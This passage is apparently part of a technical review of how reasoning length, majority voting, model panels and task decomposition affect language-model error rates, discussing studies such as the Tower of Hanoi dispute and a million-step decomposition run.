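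Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for ruined answers. They took two models with 32 billion parameters and 60 problems from the AIME competition, and fixed the reasoning at lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they appended the word "Wait", and when it reached the limit, they closed the reasoning and forced an answer. The better model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, improved quickly and then hardly at all:

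| Reasoning tokens | Correct on AIME |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

The score clearly levels off, but the decline at the end is very small. Each of the 60 problems counts for 1.7 percentage points, so a loss of 0.9 points is about half a problem. The decline is somewhat more convincing on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where the same model fell from 55.6 percent at 10,000 tokens to 53.1 percent at 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

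Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers flipped, and report that from about 7,000 tokens onwards, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. These counts are hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the table. From 8,000 tokens to the end, the paper reports 61 flips to wrong and 43 to right, yet accuracy rose from 53.8 to 54.9 percent. Accuracy would have fallen if both measures came from the same answers, so the exact crossover point is doubtful.

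Their reading of individual cases is better evidence that models abandon correct answers. They examined by hand 80 cases in which a correct answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. On one combinatorics problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, then decided it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases it made a mistake while trying a valid alternative method, and in the other 10 the text had deteriorated. The inserted "Wait" may have contributed to some of these changes, since people also suspect a mistake when they hear "wait" after giving an answer.

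### Does length cause the errors, or does confusion cause both?

Wrong answers tend to be long. When Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) let models reason until they stopped on their own, 97 percent of the models used more computation on their wrong answers than on their right ones (*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*).

Harder questions also draw longer reasoning, so we can't conclude that the extra length made the answers wrong. Even on a single question, a model that makes a mistake early may reason for longer as it tries to recover, and still give a wrong answer. In that case the mistake caused the extra length, and cutting the attempt short would only produce the wrong answer sooner. To test whether longer reasoning causes errors, an experimenter has to set the length rather than just observe it.

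Gema and colleagues' two main set-ups allow a direct comparison. They counted accuracy as falling only if it dropped by more than 2 percentage points and the margins of error did not overlap. They applied a similar rule to the grade predictions.

| Task | Imposed budget | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematical distractors | Falls for 3 of 9 models | Falls for 7 |
| Counting, with code distractors | Falls for 3 | Falls for 2 |
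| Predicting grades, with no examples | Falls for 4 | Falls for 2 |
| Logic puzzles | Falls for none, rises for 4 | Falls for all 9 |

On the logic puzzles, all nine models did worse when their reasoning was naturally longer, but when the researchers imposed longer reasoning, four improved and the other five showed no consistent trend. This is the clearest warning against using natural length to conclude that longer reasoning causes errors. Much of the decline at natural length probably comes from attempts that were already going badly. Ranking five answers to the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but not for luck in how each attempt starts.

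The same doubt applies to the study's most dramatic result. On counting questions with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent in its shortest answers to 30 percent in its longest. This drop appeared at natural length but not under imposed budgets. The smaller decline in the Claude models is stronger evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy, because it appeared in both settings.

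Telling a model to use every token on a trivial question implies that the question isn't trivial, so the model might look for hidden difficulty because of the instruction rather than the length of its reasoning. Gema and colleagues partly checked this with a third prompt that gave a budget but told the model it didn't have to use it all. The Claude models' accuracy still fell with longer reasoning on the counting questions with mathematical distractors, so the instruction to use every token was not the whole cause.

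When asked for more reasoning, a model may also add less than requested. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems and found that it used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Accuracy was flat, but the amount of reasoning rose by only about 70% when the requested amount quadrupled.

Effort settings such as those in *CAVEAT* avoid the problem of confusion, because the experimenter chooses them in advance. But *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret words such as "some" and "or", points out that they can change the model's instructions as well as the number of tokens. It treats them as a change of mode and bases its claims about length on budgets that change only the number of tokens. By that standard, GPT-5.6-Sol's improvement shows that the high setting works better, but leaves some doubt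 about how much of the benefit came from length.

Zhou and colleagues imposed length more directly than a prompt can. To show that forcing had not caused the decline in accuracy, they compared forced answers with 312 answers that had run past 8,000 tokens naturally. At the longest lengths, accuracy was similarly low, at 48.2 percent for forced answers and 47.3 percent for natural ones. This is weak support, since naturally long answers would have low accuracy even if length were harmless.

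### Wrong answers and unfinished answers

A model can also run out of budget before it answers. Most scoring systems record this as an error, although it is different from reasoning to a false conclusion.

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, separated unfinished answers from wrong ones. They gave Qwen and DeepSeek competition mathematics problems from the MATH collection, with a limit of 2,048 total output tokens. The separate reasoning mode was off, but the prompt asked for a derivation before the answer. Of 450 Qwen outputs, 49 hit the limit without reaching a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek. When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, all five attempts finished, and an automatic scorer marked three right and two wrong. Counting all five as errors at the lower limit would therefore have been premature for three of them.

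Leaving unfinished answers out of the score creates a different distortion, which Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, analyse with a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long things take to happen. At a limit of t tokens, an attempt has finished correctly, finished incorrectly, or not finished. If the probabilities of these outcomes are F₁(t), F₂(t) and S(t), then

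$$F_1(t) + F_2(t) + S(t) = 1,$$

and accuracy among finished answers is

$$A(t) = \frac{F_1(t)}{F_1(t) + F_2(t)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 attempts. After 1,000 tokens, 30 have finished correctly and 2 incorrectly, so accuracy among finished answers is 94 percent. After 4,000 tokens, 70 have finished correctly and 20 incorrectly, so accuracy among finished answers is 78 percent. Accuracy falls because the easier attempts finished first. A graph of A(t) could make longer reasoning look harmful, even though the model has solved 40 more problems and abandoned no correct answers.

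F₁(t) can't fall as t rises, because a finished attempt stays finished. So if a limit only cuts attempts off, and the score counts unfinished attempts as failures, raising the limit can lower the success rate only by chance. A real decline can appear only if the budget changes the reasoning itself, as an instruction to think harder does, or if the experimenter forces an answer at each limit, as Zhou and colleagues did. With forced answers, a model can be right at one limit and wrong at the next.

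Jiang and colleagues illustrate the three outcomes with three attempts by one Qwen3 model to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another miscalculated a remainder as 13 instead of 33, so it rejected 97 and settled on 353 after 3,032 tokens. The last was still testing small primes when it hit the 4,096-token limit. Their method treats that attempt as lasting at least 4,096 tokens and makes no assumption about whether it would have succeeded. The second attempt also shows that a wrong answer may be long because of an error made much earlier.

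### Reading the curve

If accuracy rises with more reasoning tokens, at least part of the error is resource-limited with respect to those tokens. The model may have reasoned better, or it may only have had time to finish. Lorup found that 213 of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts on 1,276 hard problems had hit a 32,000-token limit and been forced to answer. Letting them continue to 80,000 tokens produced a net gain of 32 correct answers, so most of the interrupted attempts did not turn into successes.

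If errors don't fall as the reasoning budget rises, the error may be persistent, or the model may not have reasoned for any longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave models 30 business decisions designed to provoke six well-known human biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 reasoning tokens on average whether the requested ceiling was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192, so comparing its results across those settings can't show whether longer reasoning helps. Claude Haiku 4.5 did reason for longer, going from no reasoning tokens to an average of 620, and its susceptibility to the biases still didn't reliably fall. This is stronger evidence that the biases persist, though 620 tokens is a modest amount of reasoning.

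Navon and Gopher's warning about varying only one resource applies here too. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring decreased on all five anchoring items, which longer reasoning had not achieved. Five items are too few to be sure of the effect, but the result suggests that one extra sentence can reduce an error that a thousand extra tokens of reasoning do not.

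A flat average can also hide gains from longer reasoning on some questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares short and long answers to the same question and finds that length matters mostly on questions a model gets right some of the time. Accuracy is high on the easiest questions and low on the hardest at almost any length. A benchmark made up mainly of very easy and very hard questions will therefore show little effect from longer reasoning, even if the model benefits from it on questions of middling difficulty.

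A decline in performance as reasoning gets longer is, by itself, poor evidence of a defective representation, meaning a faulty internal state that the model uses to produce its answers. Opus 4 counted two games correctly before the long reasoning began and again in the middle of it, so it had what it needed for the right answer and went wrong afterwards. The grades task also supports this. When Gema and colleagues put 8 or 16 students with their real grades into the prompt, the decline under imposed reasoning budgets disappeared for every model except OpenAI's o3-mini. The examples gave the models better information to reason from, without adding reasoning tokens or changing the network's parameters.

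The quick answers may have been right for a shallow reason. A model that always counts the objects in the first sentence will answer 2 without understanding that the percentages are irrelevant, and longer reasoning may only expose that lack of understanding. Accuracy on these questions can't settle this, because the answer is always 2. A better test would include questions where one of the later details matters, such as a friend taking the video game home. If the quick answers are right on those too, the model can tell relevant details from irrelevant ones, and the longer reasoning causes the errors.

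## Do errors shrink when many answers are combined?

A model can answer the same question many times instead of reasoning for longer. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the standard method for combining the answers, called self-consistency. It samples many worked solutions, ignores the working and returns the most frequent final answer. The name is slightly misleading, because the method doesn't check the solutions for contradictions.

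*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the original result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5 percent right with one solution per problem and 74.4 percent right with a vote among 40 solutions. Voting reduced errors by about two fifths without making any single solution longer or better.

### When a vote finds the right answer

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, give a formula for when this works. For one question, let p be the share of samples that are correct and κ the share of the wrong samples that give the most popular wrong answer. The margin is

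$$\Delta = p - \kappa(1 - p).$$

The last term is the share of all votes that go to the most popular wrong answer, so the margin is the right answer's expected lead over that answer. As independent samples accumulate, the chance that the vote fails shrinks exponentially if the margin is positive, and the chance that it succeeds shrinks exponentially if the margin is negative. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, so drawing more can't make a negative margin positive.

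Take two invented questions, each of which a model answers correctly in 40 percent of samples. On the "scatter" question, the wrong samples split evenly among four answers, with 15 percent of the votes each. The margin is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. On the "trap" question, 55 percent of samples agree on one wrong answer and the last 5 percent give another, so the margin is 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15. If a coin toss settles ties, the vote is right this often:

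| Number of votes | Scatter question | Trap question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 40 | about 95% | about 16% |
| 100 | over 99% | about 6% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of scatter and trap questions, accuracy would rise from 40 percent with one sample to about 55 percent with 40 samples, then fall to 53 percent with 100 and eventually to 50. Researchers have also seen voting accuracy rise and then fall on real tasks, and *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites the same explanation, a mixture of easy and hard questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is therefore wrong to say that accuracy always improves with more samples.

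With unlimited samples, voting accuracy settles at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this the modal ceiling. The chance that at least one sample is right keeps rising as samples are added. On the trap question, ten samples include a right answer 99.4 percent of the time, but a vote usually doesn't select it. A separate judge or checking program might select it, but it might also overturn votes that were right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the wrong votes corrected (rescues) and the right votes overturned (regressions) separately, because overall accuracy shows only the difference between them.

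Trap questions are common in difficult material. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote among 64 samples with a single sample on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the problems for one small model and 65.7 percent for another. The harm is smaller than these percentages suggest, because if a model gets a problem right one time in ten, voting can lower its accuracy on that problem by at most ten percentage points, while it may raise accuracy on another problem by much more.

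### Bias and variance

Statisticians separate an error that repeats from one that changes. A thermometer that always shows two degrees too much has a bias, and averaging a hundred readings leaves it two degrees out. If its readings instead jump around the true temperature, the error is variance, and the average comes close to the truth. For squared errors,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

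To apply this to a multiple-choice question, we write each answer as a row of zeros with a 1 at the chosen option, then average the rows. Bias is the distance from this average to the right answer, and variance is the spread of individual answers around the average. The scatter and trap questions both have a total error of 1.20. On the scatter question, 0.45 of this is squared bias and 0.75 is variance. On the trap question, 0.665 is squared bias and 0.535 is variance.

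Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the share of error that is variance error-incoherence. For a set of questions they add up the variance and divide it by the total error:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the model errs in the same way every time, and a value of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction. The measure is statistical and does not detect logical contradictions. The scatter question scores 62.5 percent and the trap question 44.6 percent.

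These scores are a poor guide to whether voting will work. Voting makes the result worse on the trap question, even though nearly half the error there is variance, and it solves the scatter question despite plenty of bias. This happens because the measure averages the answers, whereas a vote picks the most common one. The rule that voting removes variance but not bias is more accurate under a cruder measure that counts answers only as right or wrong, where bias is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Hägele and colleagues calculate this version too, but can't turn it into a score for a whole benchmark because its bias and variance don't add up across questions.

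### What *The Hot Mess of AI* measured

Hägele and colleagues asked whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and questions about a model's attitudes to things like being switched off.

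The measurements generally used at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, these were three samples for each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The measured variance therefore includes the effect of the examples as well as the randomness of sampling.

Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples from o4-mini for every GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities in ensembles of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the ensemble size, and bias didn't change. Averaging independent samples always has this effect, so the result confirms the method but is little evidence about o4-mini in particular. On the scatter question, averaging 15 answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to 0.05 and leave the squared bias at 0.45. They add that an agent often can't use this remedy because it can't undo an action and try again. When it can, it could vote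 after each step of a long task and catch a slip before it affects later steps.

Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Error-incoherence was much more strongly linked to natural reasoning length. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. The similar accuracy rules out the simple explanation that the long attempts were mostly ones that had already failed. However, natural length was an unreliable guide to the effect of reasoning in Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles, where controlled length often gave the opposite result.

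Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) fell as the models grew. On the hardest, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

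### The dispute over "incoherence"

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that readers will take "incoherence" in its ordinary sense. Because the paper measures incoherence as variance's share of error, a model can reduce both bias and variance and still score as more incoherent. If squared bias falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while variance falls from 0.5 to 0.3, error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent. A broken model that gives one answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter on the post adds that the measure would penalise randomising, which is the best strategy in some games. This objection matters little for GPQA or MMLU, where every question has one right answer.

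The researchers accepted the criticism of their wording. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post. The revised post refers specifically to errors throughout and now describes an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence.

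Sohl-Dickstein still defends the paper, arguing that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of its three settings. One of those was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions by intelligence or coherence. The other used tiny networks, of at most 5 million parameters, trained to imitate a mathematical procedure. The mixed result came from the third setting, the only one that measured the errors of working language models, so it deserves the most weight.

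The finding about length has better support, but its cause is unclear. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may also have lost track of something it read thousands of tokens earlier, or never looked for a fact it needed. It proposes repeating the important information just before the decision to see whether the error goes away. It doesn't report any results from this test, but the test is sensible because it changes the model's input and adds hardly any computation.

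### Wrong answers that repeat

Shen and Yao studied questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond on which a vote among 20 samples had failed. The wrong samples were more concentrated on the same answer than chance would predict, and on many questions they all gave the same one. Concentration was higher in larger models and in models built for reasoning. Some of this concentration comes from selecting questions where the vote failed, since scattered errors seldom win a vote.

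They also asked models to answer at once and then to answer the same question after reasoning. The table gives the share of initially wrong answers that the model repeated exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 26% | 32% |
| DetectBench (finding implicit evidence) | 36% | 35% |
| MuSR (problems told as stories) | 62% | 59% |

Results vary more between benchmarks than between models. Reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's error rate from 52 to 29 percent on MMLU-Pro, so much of that error was resource-limited. On MuSR, it cut the error rate only from 42 to 40 percent. Repeating a wrong answer after reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning only justified the first answer. The model can also choose the same plausible wrong option twice for separate reasons.

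A model might still correct an error by recognising which of its answers is better. To test this, Shen and Yao took cases where Qwen3-8B was confident of one answer partway through its reasoning but finished with another. They removed the labels, balanced the order and asked the model to choose. It picked the later answer in over 95 percent of cases. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose correctly 0 percent of the time on MuSR and 6.7 percent on MMLU-Pro. These percentages appear to represent 0 of 18 cases and 1 of 15, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the model clearly tended to choose the wrong answer.

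This may reflect a preference for longer reasoning more than a preference for its own conclusions. Three other models that read the complete reasoning also chose the later answer more than 90 percent of the time. When they read summaries of roughly equal length instead, the figure dropped to 70 percent on MuSR and 62 percent on MMLU-Pro.

Shen and Yao infer that more computation from the same model adds no evidence, and that only changing models can turn a negative margin positive. This holds for extra samples drawn under the same conditions, but it goes too far for reasoning, which can change both p and κ. Althoubi separates the two resources by running Qwen3 models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters with reasoning mode on and off, eight times per problem, on five benchmarks.

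In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the models reasoned. For the larger model on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the chance of a match was 49 percent with reasoning and 30 percent without. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37 to 14 percent on average, so it removed many errors that a vote might not have corrected. On MATH-500, taking a vote over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

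Even a unanimous wrong answer may not reflect what the model represents as true. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tests whether agreement indicates correctness. According to Althoubi, one of its checks shuffled the order of the answer options, and the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50 to 29 percent. Part of the agreement came from a tendency to choose options in certain positions. Collecting more votes without shuffling the options would not have revealed this.

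### Votes among different models

Different models should make different errors, so a mixed panel should do better than repeated samples of one model. Shen and Yao compared the two on questions where Qwen3-8B had changed its answer during reasoning. On such questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several articles, a panel of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini reached the right answer 54 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for three fresh samples of Qwen3-8B. On MuSR the gap was much smaller, with 56 percent for the panel and 51 percent for the samples. The panel may have done better because its models were more accurate on these questions, rather than because they were different from each other.

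Models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that accurate models do so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote among all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap, because a majority of weaker models can outvote a strong one. Some shared "errors" may also be faults in the answer key, which would make up a larger share of the best models' apparent errors.

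Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much variety can help. Suppose two models judge the same claims and wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false ones. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim at the rate

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept the same false claim in 9.8 percent of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this shared error rate to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent.

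Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a different type of classifier, shared error was slightly higher across families than within them. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if that model is less accurate.

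### What a vote reveals about an error

If a vote removes an error, the model had no settled belief in the wrong answer, since it gave the right one more often than any other. The error is resource-limited with respect to samples. It doesn't follow that any single attempt was short of computation, because variance and a shortage of computation are different things, and either can occur without the other:

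| | More reasoning would help | More reasoning would not help |
|---|---|---|
| The answers vary | Slips at different points in a long multiplication | Guesses at the opening date of an obscure railway station |
| The same wrong answer returns | Huginn's "jars", if it always stopped after a few rounds | A false date learned in training |

The railway guesses may vary a great deal, but the limit is in the data, so a vote would only select the most popular guess. By contrast, if Huginn answered "jars" every time it stopped early, a vote over a thousand samples would still return "jars", while a few more rounds of computation could correct it. An error that survives voting has therefore been shown to persist only across samples. Before concluding anything more, an experimenter should vary the length of reasoning under controlled conditions and supply any facts the model might lack.

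Voting can also remove some contradictions between answers. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one in which sixty-one is less than seventy-two and one in which it is greater. If a model accepted the true sentence in 70 percent of samples and the false one in 40 percent, it would contradict itself 46 percent of the time when judging each once, by accepting both or rejecting both. With a majority vote over many samples for each sentence, it would almost always accept only the true one, so the contradictions would come from variance.

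If the model accepts each sentence in 90 percent of samples, a single pair of answers contradicts itself 82 percent of the time, and a pair of majority votes over many samples nearly always does. Both votes are stable, but they can't both be right. Such contradictions are common in the models that Gorbett and colleagues tested. When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, both also accepted its true opposite in 30 to 78 percent of cases, even after a correction for a general tendency to answer yes. Repeatedly sampling one wording would not reveal the contradiction, because it appears only when someone also asks about the opposite claim.

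## Do errors shrink when a task is split into smaller steps?

A model that gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time will get through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. If every step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and the model can't repair a mistake, its chance of finishing t steps is pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

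$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99 percent it is 6,931. These three models would score almost identically on a test of single steps.

The puzzle at the centre of this subject is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on one of them. The solver moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to transfer the whole stack to another peg. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk doubles the work. The table shows how often a model would solve the puzzle if its error rate per move never changed:

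| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

When success is plotted against the number of disks, the 99 percent model seems to lose the ability between five and eight disks, though it is no worse at any single move. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) propose that genuine reasoning should decline gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But they also give the compounding formula for this puzzle and note that it produces a sharp collapse, so their test can't separate the two explanations here.

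Compounding errors don't explain every collapse in accuracy. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one leading model counted items exactly at almost every length up to 317, then began to fail within a narrow range of lengths. Independent errors would have lowered its accuracy slowly. A model that counts 300 items correctly 95 percent of the time should still count 600 correctly about 90 percent of the time.

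### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. They also compared the first two models with versions that didn't reason. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones all the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

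As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although most models were far below their token limits. The models also failed at about the same size when the prompt included a complete algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following a procedure should take much less computation than discovering one. They concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

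*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the failures on the experiment's design. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a full solution with 12 or 13 disks at most, and the original tests used more. Some models had stopped partway and written that they were keeping the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

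Lawsen's other objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the original study had counted these cases as failures.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the towers above 12 disks, but defended their conclusion. Their best argument is that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, long before the models ran out of space. This is a good answer to the claim about output limits. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed on puzzles much smaller than the largest that would fit, and suggests that they cut their answers short unnecessarily, but that would not explain an illegal move at step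 40.

Compounding errors would also produce an early mistake. A model that errs once in 40 moves will complete 255 moves about once in 600 attempts. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by switching off random sampling in DeepSeek-R1. The model did slightly worse, failing completely at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2 percent with sampling. But errors can compound without randomness, because a model that always chooses the most likely token can still go wrong at some positions, and a longer puzzle contains more such positions.

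A constant error rate doesn't fit their results either. At one error in 40 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but it was nearly perfect. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and only after about 100 moves with 10. Its error rate per move therefore seems to have risen as the puzzle grew. The drop in reasoning tokens may have contributed, and because of it, these results don't show what longer reasoning would have achieved on the large puzzles.

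River crossing was stronger evidence of a failure to plan. Three pairs need only 11 moves, yet the models usually went wrong by the fourth or fifth, much too early for an accumulation of rare slips to be the cause. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable crossings. Gemini had little trouble with two-seat boats, with which the earlier models had failed at three pairs, and it reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. But it struggled with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, a crossing that takes far fewer moves but has very few solutions.

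On the Tower of Hanoi, the same researchers asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress. Shorter answers alone were not enough, and each request still required the model to plan from the middle of the puzzle.

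Later models go further, but unevenly. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73 percent of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems unaided and Gemini 3 Flash solved 76 percent, while the larger GPT-5 solved 34 percent. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and still found that accuracy dropped steeply beyond a certain puzzle size. There appear to be no published results on these puzzles for the strongest models of late 2026.

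### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk version of the puzzle, which needs 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Splitting a task into parts that a model solves separately is called decomposition, and they split this one as finely as possible, calling the model afresh for each move.

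Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and the software put both into the next prompt.

The software also held a vote on every move. It kept drawing answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p, its only rival has probability 1 − p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is

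$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

Meyerson and colleagues saw error rates of roughly one in a thousand on short replies. At that rate, the formula gives these chances of completing 20 disks:

| Required lead | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|
| 1 (accept the first answer) | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Splitting the task without voting would have produced about a thousand wrong moves. Voting on long answers fails because they almost never match. At the same error rate, an answer that covers 10,000 moves is entirely right about once in 22,000 attempts, so the software would need tens of thousands of answers before two correct ones agreed. The computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per answer, but with one move per answer, the total grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

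The formula assumes that the model doesn't keep making the same mistake at the same position. This was nearly true. When GPT-4.1-mini was tested twice on the same 10,000 positions, it got none of them wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time. This removed some of the repeated mistakes. Even so, move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle, because the model sometimes mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right move won, but if that mistake had been somewhat more common there, the whole run would have failed.

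### When a model reads its own mistakes

A fresh call for every move also keeps the model from seeing its earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues measured how much seeing those errors can hurt performance. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the facts the model needed, so it only had to carry out the steps.

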